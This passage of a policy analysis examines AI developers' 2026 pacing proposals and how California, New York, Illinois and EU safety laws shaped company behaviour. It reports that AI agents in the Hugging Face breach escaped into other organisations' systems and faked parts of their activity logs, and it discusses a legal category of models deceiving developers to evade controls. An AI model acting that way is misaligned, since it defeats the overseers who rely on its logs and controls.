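By November, developers still had no shared definition of pacing. Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 18, 2026) that "no one knows what that means". Without a definition, opponents could attack proposals nobody had made, and supporters could promise benefits that might never arrive.

Anthropic then acted alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities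 research.

These steps probably slow dangerous AI less than they appear to. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is presumably in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

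Amodei's proposal for legislation shows how much competition limits what one company will do. He suggested that the law might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which is four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days. If Anthropic thinks the longer wait is about right when it applies to every developer, 14 days is roughly the delay it is prepared to risk on its own.

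On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

An agreement like that needs a way to measure ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score means better predictions. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that auditors can calculate on text the model has not seen.

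Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while building the abilities the limit was supposed to restrain.

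This exchange is more useful than a general endorsement of slowing down, because the two companies were finally arguing about a specific number. It also shows how far they still were from a framework. Three months after the appeal, they had not agreed on what to measure:

| What the legislators asked for | White House accord | Anthropic's steps | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers take part | Six signers, including a chip maker | One company | Invites other developers |
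| They negotiate it together | They signed one text | No | Not yet |
| It slows development until safety catches up | No | A short delay | Yes, if developers agree on limits |
| Third parties can verify it | Auditors check controls, not speed | Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic | Depends on the measure |

No joint pacing framework exists. This is much more certain than any explanation of why companies acted, because a framework involving several competitors and an outside verifier would be hard to keep secret for long.

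### Whether the legislators influenced any of this

No frontier developer is known to have replied publicly to the five legislators. This is only weak evidence that the companies ignored the legislators, because the developers' lobbyists deal with them over state laws and could have replied by telephone.

Before the appeal, Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July, and OpenAI had paused some training in August. Amodei published his essay ten days after the appeal, and Anthropic announced its delay within three months. The appeal could have brought the essay forward by a few days, but it can't have introduced him to the idea.

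The content matches fairly well, because Amodei proposed both outside verification and an agreement between developers. He also wrote of "our pacing framework", but those are ordinary words for the subject, and he linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the employees' website. The case for the legislators' influence would be much stronger if a developer had adopted their name for the framework or their rule about when it should end.

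Other events could also explain any changes developers made after the appeal. METR and Redwood had published their findings on the Hugging Face breach a week earlier. An Anthropic researcher then resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity, which Huamani and Chan place just before the industry leaders' calls to slow down. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a binding bill within days, and Hawley and Blumenthal were soon pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A developer worried about legislation had more to fear from those bills than from an appeal that carried no penalty.

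The companies' explanations also do not suggest that the legislators influenced them. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was the appeal. In November he cited the White House accord as a call for similar steps across the industry. He had little reason to hide any influence from the legislators, since he was asking for regulation and they supported it.

Wiener was on good terms with Anthropic's allies. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that his campaign for Congress received more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. Wiener said the group backed him because he was the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation. The appeal and Anthropic's proposals came from people who already agreed on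 a good deal, so their resemblance is weak evidence of which side influenced the other.

The legislators addressed every frontier developer, so there are no unaddressed ones for comparison. Because the developers all received the same appeal, it also cannot explain why Anthropic delayed a training run while OpenAI proposed limits on ability.

On its own, Anthropic's training delay is an announced change, the third step of the outcome scale, because outsiders cannot yet confirm that the run has not started. The embedded evaluators may already belong on the fourth step. The legislators probably deserve very little credit for either. They asked for a joint framework, and that request has produced only proposals.

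The employees probably had more influence than the legislators. More than a thousand employees, including several chief scientists, could pressure a company in ways that a legislator in Albany or Springfield could not. In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This account flatters Anthropic, and he gives no figures, but it fits the extra term in the threat model for what a company gains from its own staff.

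The appeal may still have helped. Executives who favoured slowing down could cite it when colleagues worried about looking weak, and it put on record that the sponsors of the strictest state laws would welcome an agreement. Neither effect can be tested with public evidence, and either would have been small compared with the effect of the breach.

Wiener won his seat in November and will enter Congress in January. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reported on December 3 that he wants a strong federal regulator, whistleblower protections, mandatory testing and audits, and a way to shut models down. None of these measures would require developers to agree with each other first.

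## What developers changed when the requests became law

California's Senate Bill 53, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener and enacted in September 2025, turned some of the AI industry's voluntary promises into law. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to test their models and set up safety protocols, and the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", according to a release from Wiener's office. Since January 1, 2026, California has been able to penalize large developers that break their own published safety policies.

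Because the requests became law, it is possible to compare what companies do when legislators ask with what they do when legislators can punish them. A letter is more fairly compared with the laws that legislators have actually passed, which have large gaps, than with an imaginary law that everyone obeys.

### What the laws require

California's heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities and reduces the risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

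New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and became the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The European Union's AI Act covers all general-purpose models but applies its safety duties only to the most advanced ones.

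| Law | Duties begin | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2, 2025 | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
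| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | 72 hours, or 24 if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | Civil penalties, with a separate amount for repeat violations |

Legislators had asked for most of these things before. Blumenthal wanted independent testing and disclosure of risks in 2023, and the letters to OpenAI in 2024 were largely about whistleblowers. But only the European and Californian duties are in force, so a before-and-after comparison is possible only for those two laws.

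### Companies that had a framework already

The framework is the central duty in California's law, and the best-known developers had all written one, or at least a draft, long before it applied to them:

| Company | First safety framework | Time before California's duty began | EU code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Over two years | Signed |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | About two years | Signed |
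| Google | May 2024 | About 19 months | Signed |
| Amazon | February 2025 | At least 10 months | Signed |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | At least 10 months | Signed |
| Meta | February 2025 | At least 10 months | Refused |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025 | At least 10 months | Signed the safety chapter only |

California's legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, reproduces this finding.

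On this one safeguard, the request made at the Seoul summit did more than the statute. Four of the seven companies published their first framework as the Seoul deadline arrived, and all seven had one before California required it. But a company that wrote a framework in February 2025 could reasonably have expected to need one soon anyway. In August 2024, six months before the deadline, the EU AI Act had entered into force and California's legislature had passed a stricter bill by Wiener.

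California's law mainly changed what happens after a developer publishes its safety framework. A developer that ignores its own framework now risks a lawsuit from the attorney general, rather than the embarrassment it risked in 2024. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, so the law evidently doesn't stop developers from abandoning strong promises.

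The pattern is similar for whistleblower protection at OpenAI, which had opened its hotline and released former staff from their exit agreements by May 2024. The law may add less than its sponsors hoped. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of workers who qualify. There is too little public evidence to say whether any other developer treated its staff differently after January.

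### A reporting law that missed the breach

California's incident rule failed its first serious test, the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The site found that the law also did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, even though their models had got into other organisations' systems too.

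The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) took apart in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury or, for the largest disasters, more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth could fit a breach in which nobody was hurt, and it has three conditions:

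1. The model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the first two conditions were arguably met. The case for the first became stronger in late August, when METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The third is the hardest to meet, because stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than killing 50 people. A developer has to report only if all three are met, and an outsider often couldn't judge any of them without the facts that a report would contain.

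New York and Illinois adopted the same definition. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to a report that a developer may never have to make. New York has given its financial regulator broad power to write rules, which might let the regulator clarify the doubtful cases.

California's reporting duty is not known to have produced any information about the breach. OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 escapes to Bonta's investigators. Bonta had served the company with a subpoena on September 30, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. The power to investigate was more useful for finding out what had happened than either Casar's letter or the duty to report.

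Companies may have filed reports on other incidents. Cal OES promises developers confidentiality on the page that lists the state's reporting channel, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so outsiders cannot count the reports. Legislators seem to know little more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

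### How much a $1 million penalty weighs

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty is 0.002% of that revenue, equivalent to $1 for a person who earns $50,000 a year. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, it is equivalent to about $100. The European maximum of 3% of revenue would be equivalent to $1,500. The Californian penalty therefore matters least to the companies with the most capable models, while the European maximum rises with a company's revenue.

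Suppose a safeguard in the framework costs $20 million a year to run. A developer that cared only about the penalty would drop the safeguard unless it expected to pay for at least 20 violations a year. Nobody knows how a court would count violations. A missing safeguard could be one violation or one for every day it is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what constitutes a violation of a company's own framework "remains legally unclear".

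Funk's study of a one-franc fine and Swiss voters suggests that a $1 million penalty may still matter, particularly at companies whose staff already believe in the framework. A finding that a company broke a safety law would also cost it far more than $1 million in lost customers. But both effects depend on somebody catching the violation.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law's weakest point is that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

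The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", Fortune reported. This appears to be the February release that House members asked about in their August letter. If so, the same suspected breach prompted a complaint under a binding law and a question in a non-binding letter, and neither has led to a known penalty.

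When Bonta did sue OpenAI in November, the reported claims rested on much older and broader law. The complaint alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total would be $2.5 billion if a court counted each of a million misled users as a separate violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

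*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major developer has found. That is a fair complaint about a lawsuit and a reason to prefer a statute that applies to everyone. It also shows why general law may worry developers more than such a statute. It is harder for a company to know which of its safety claims a court might later call deceptive than to check whether it has published a framework.

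### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can show compliance by following the code, while those that don't must show it by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

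The Act had already passed, so signing the code could not make a law less likely. Signing instead offers a cheaper and more predictable way to satisfy the regulator. If a company would spend $15 million on lawyers and tests to work out its own method, but $10 million to follow the code, it should sign even if it dislikes the law.

Euronews reported on August 1, 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list. Samsung, Naver and Zhipu AI signed the commitments at Seoul but are not on the list. They may have had less business at stake in Europe.

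Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews. Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, which no regulator enforced. Signing the code would, for the first time, have given a regulator commitments to hold Meta to. Kaplan's objection may have been sincere, but the sequence suggests that a company's willingness to make a promise depends partly on who can enforce it.

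xAI went the other way. It had not joined the White House commitments, and it released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, but it signed the chapter on safety and security. It left out the chapters on transparency and copyright, for which it must show compliance in some other way.

Outsiders can't easily see what the signatories then changed, because the frameworks they must give the EU's AI Office may not be made public. Those frameworks have to meet set criteria, which is more than the Seoul commitments required. The Commission accepted that companies might need time to put some measures in place, such as cybersecurity. On the outcome scale, a signature counts as an announced change. Google's switch to same-day safety reports fits the timing of the European duties, but Google was also under other pressures.

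### Stragglers and leaders

The evidence so far is against the common argument that binding law is needed to get safety frameworks from companies that ignore voluntary requests, since the stragglers had already responded to the Seoul commitments. Wiener's office made that argument when it promised "a level playing field". The argument is more plausible for the quality of what companies disclose. Meta and xAI had the thinnest safety documents in 2025, and both now have duties under European law whether or not they signed anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published that February, judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws had affected companies' practices.

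An opposite argument is that law lowers the most careful companies to a common minimum. California's law does give developers a reason to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking their own frameworks. If one company promises to test its models every month but does so every second month, while another promises one test a year and carries it out, only the first has broken the law, even though it tests six times as often.

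The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates developers on safety, warned in 2026 that many of them were quietly weakening their commitments, KQED reported. But the trend began before the law. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Google were already narrowing the set of models they reported on, and Anthropic attributed the change in its commitments to competition.

The leading developers' actions in the autumn of 2026 are also evidence against the idea that the legal minimum became a ceiling. OpenAI twice paused training and let assessors into the company, and Anthropic delayed a training run, none of which California required. The breach explains most of this better than any law does, but companies that had settled for the legal minimum would not have done it.

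The levelling down is easier to see in the statutes. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90% before any of its duties took effect. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but his 2025 law left out both.

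Illinois then restored the audit requirement. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that companies will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so one state's audit rule could cover the whole country from 2028. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers estimate their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market. That share is too large for a developer to give up to avoid paying for an audit.

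OpenAI's position changed during the same period. In August 2025 it asked California to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A year later, after the breach, it asked the state to make SB 53 tougher (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company that is already paying for safeguards gains when a law makes its rivals pay too. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* pointed out that OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session and had not said what it would do if the amendments failed.

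### Whether anyone believes in a federal law

In August 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 and called its concerns "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in late September. The letter was non-binding, but it helped defeat the bill, though it was not the only cause, since OpenAI and others in the industry had also opposed SB 1047. Wiener believes his bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Two of the signers, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna said regulation belongs at the federal level.

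Congress has not passed a general AI law, and much of its debate has been about stopping states from regulating AI. After the Senate voted down a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected in November, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). On December 11, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that interfered with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

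This weakens legislators' statements in two ways. First, a developer sees little chance of a strict federal law, so *p0*, the chance of a law if the developer does nothing, stays low. Second, a federal law might cost the developer less than the state laws it replaced. If the state laws cost $30 million a year and the federal law cost $10 million, the developer would save $20 million a year and would welcome any sign in a letter that Congress might finally act.

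The effort to override state laws also gives developers less reason to fear penalties under them. If a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that Congress or a court will remove a duty before anyone enforces it, the expected penalty falls by 40%. In 2026, that developer may see building an expensive system to meet Illinois's requirements in 2028 as a waste of money.

States have kept legislating anyway. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks, with three laws already passed and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) suggest that California's experience could provide evidence for federal policy. They also think the state will need to strengthen its model assessment and incident reporting.

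A stricter federal law has also become more plausible since the breach. Senators from both parties have bills ready, Amodei has asked for government power to block risky training, and Wiener takes his seat in January. But Congress has fast-tracked nothing since 2023, so developers may reasonably wait for a committee vote before spending money to prevent a law or prepare for one.
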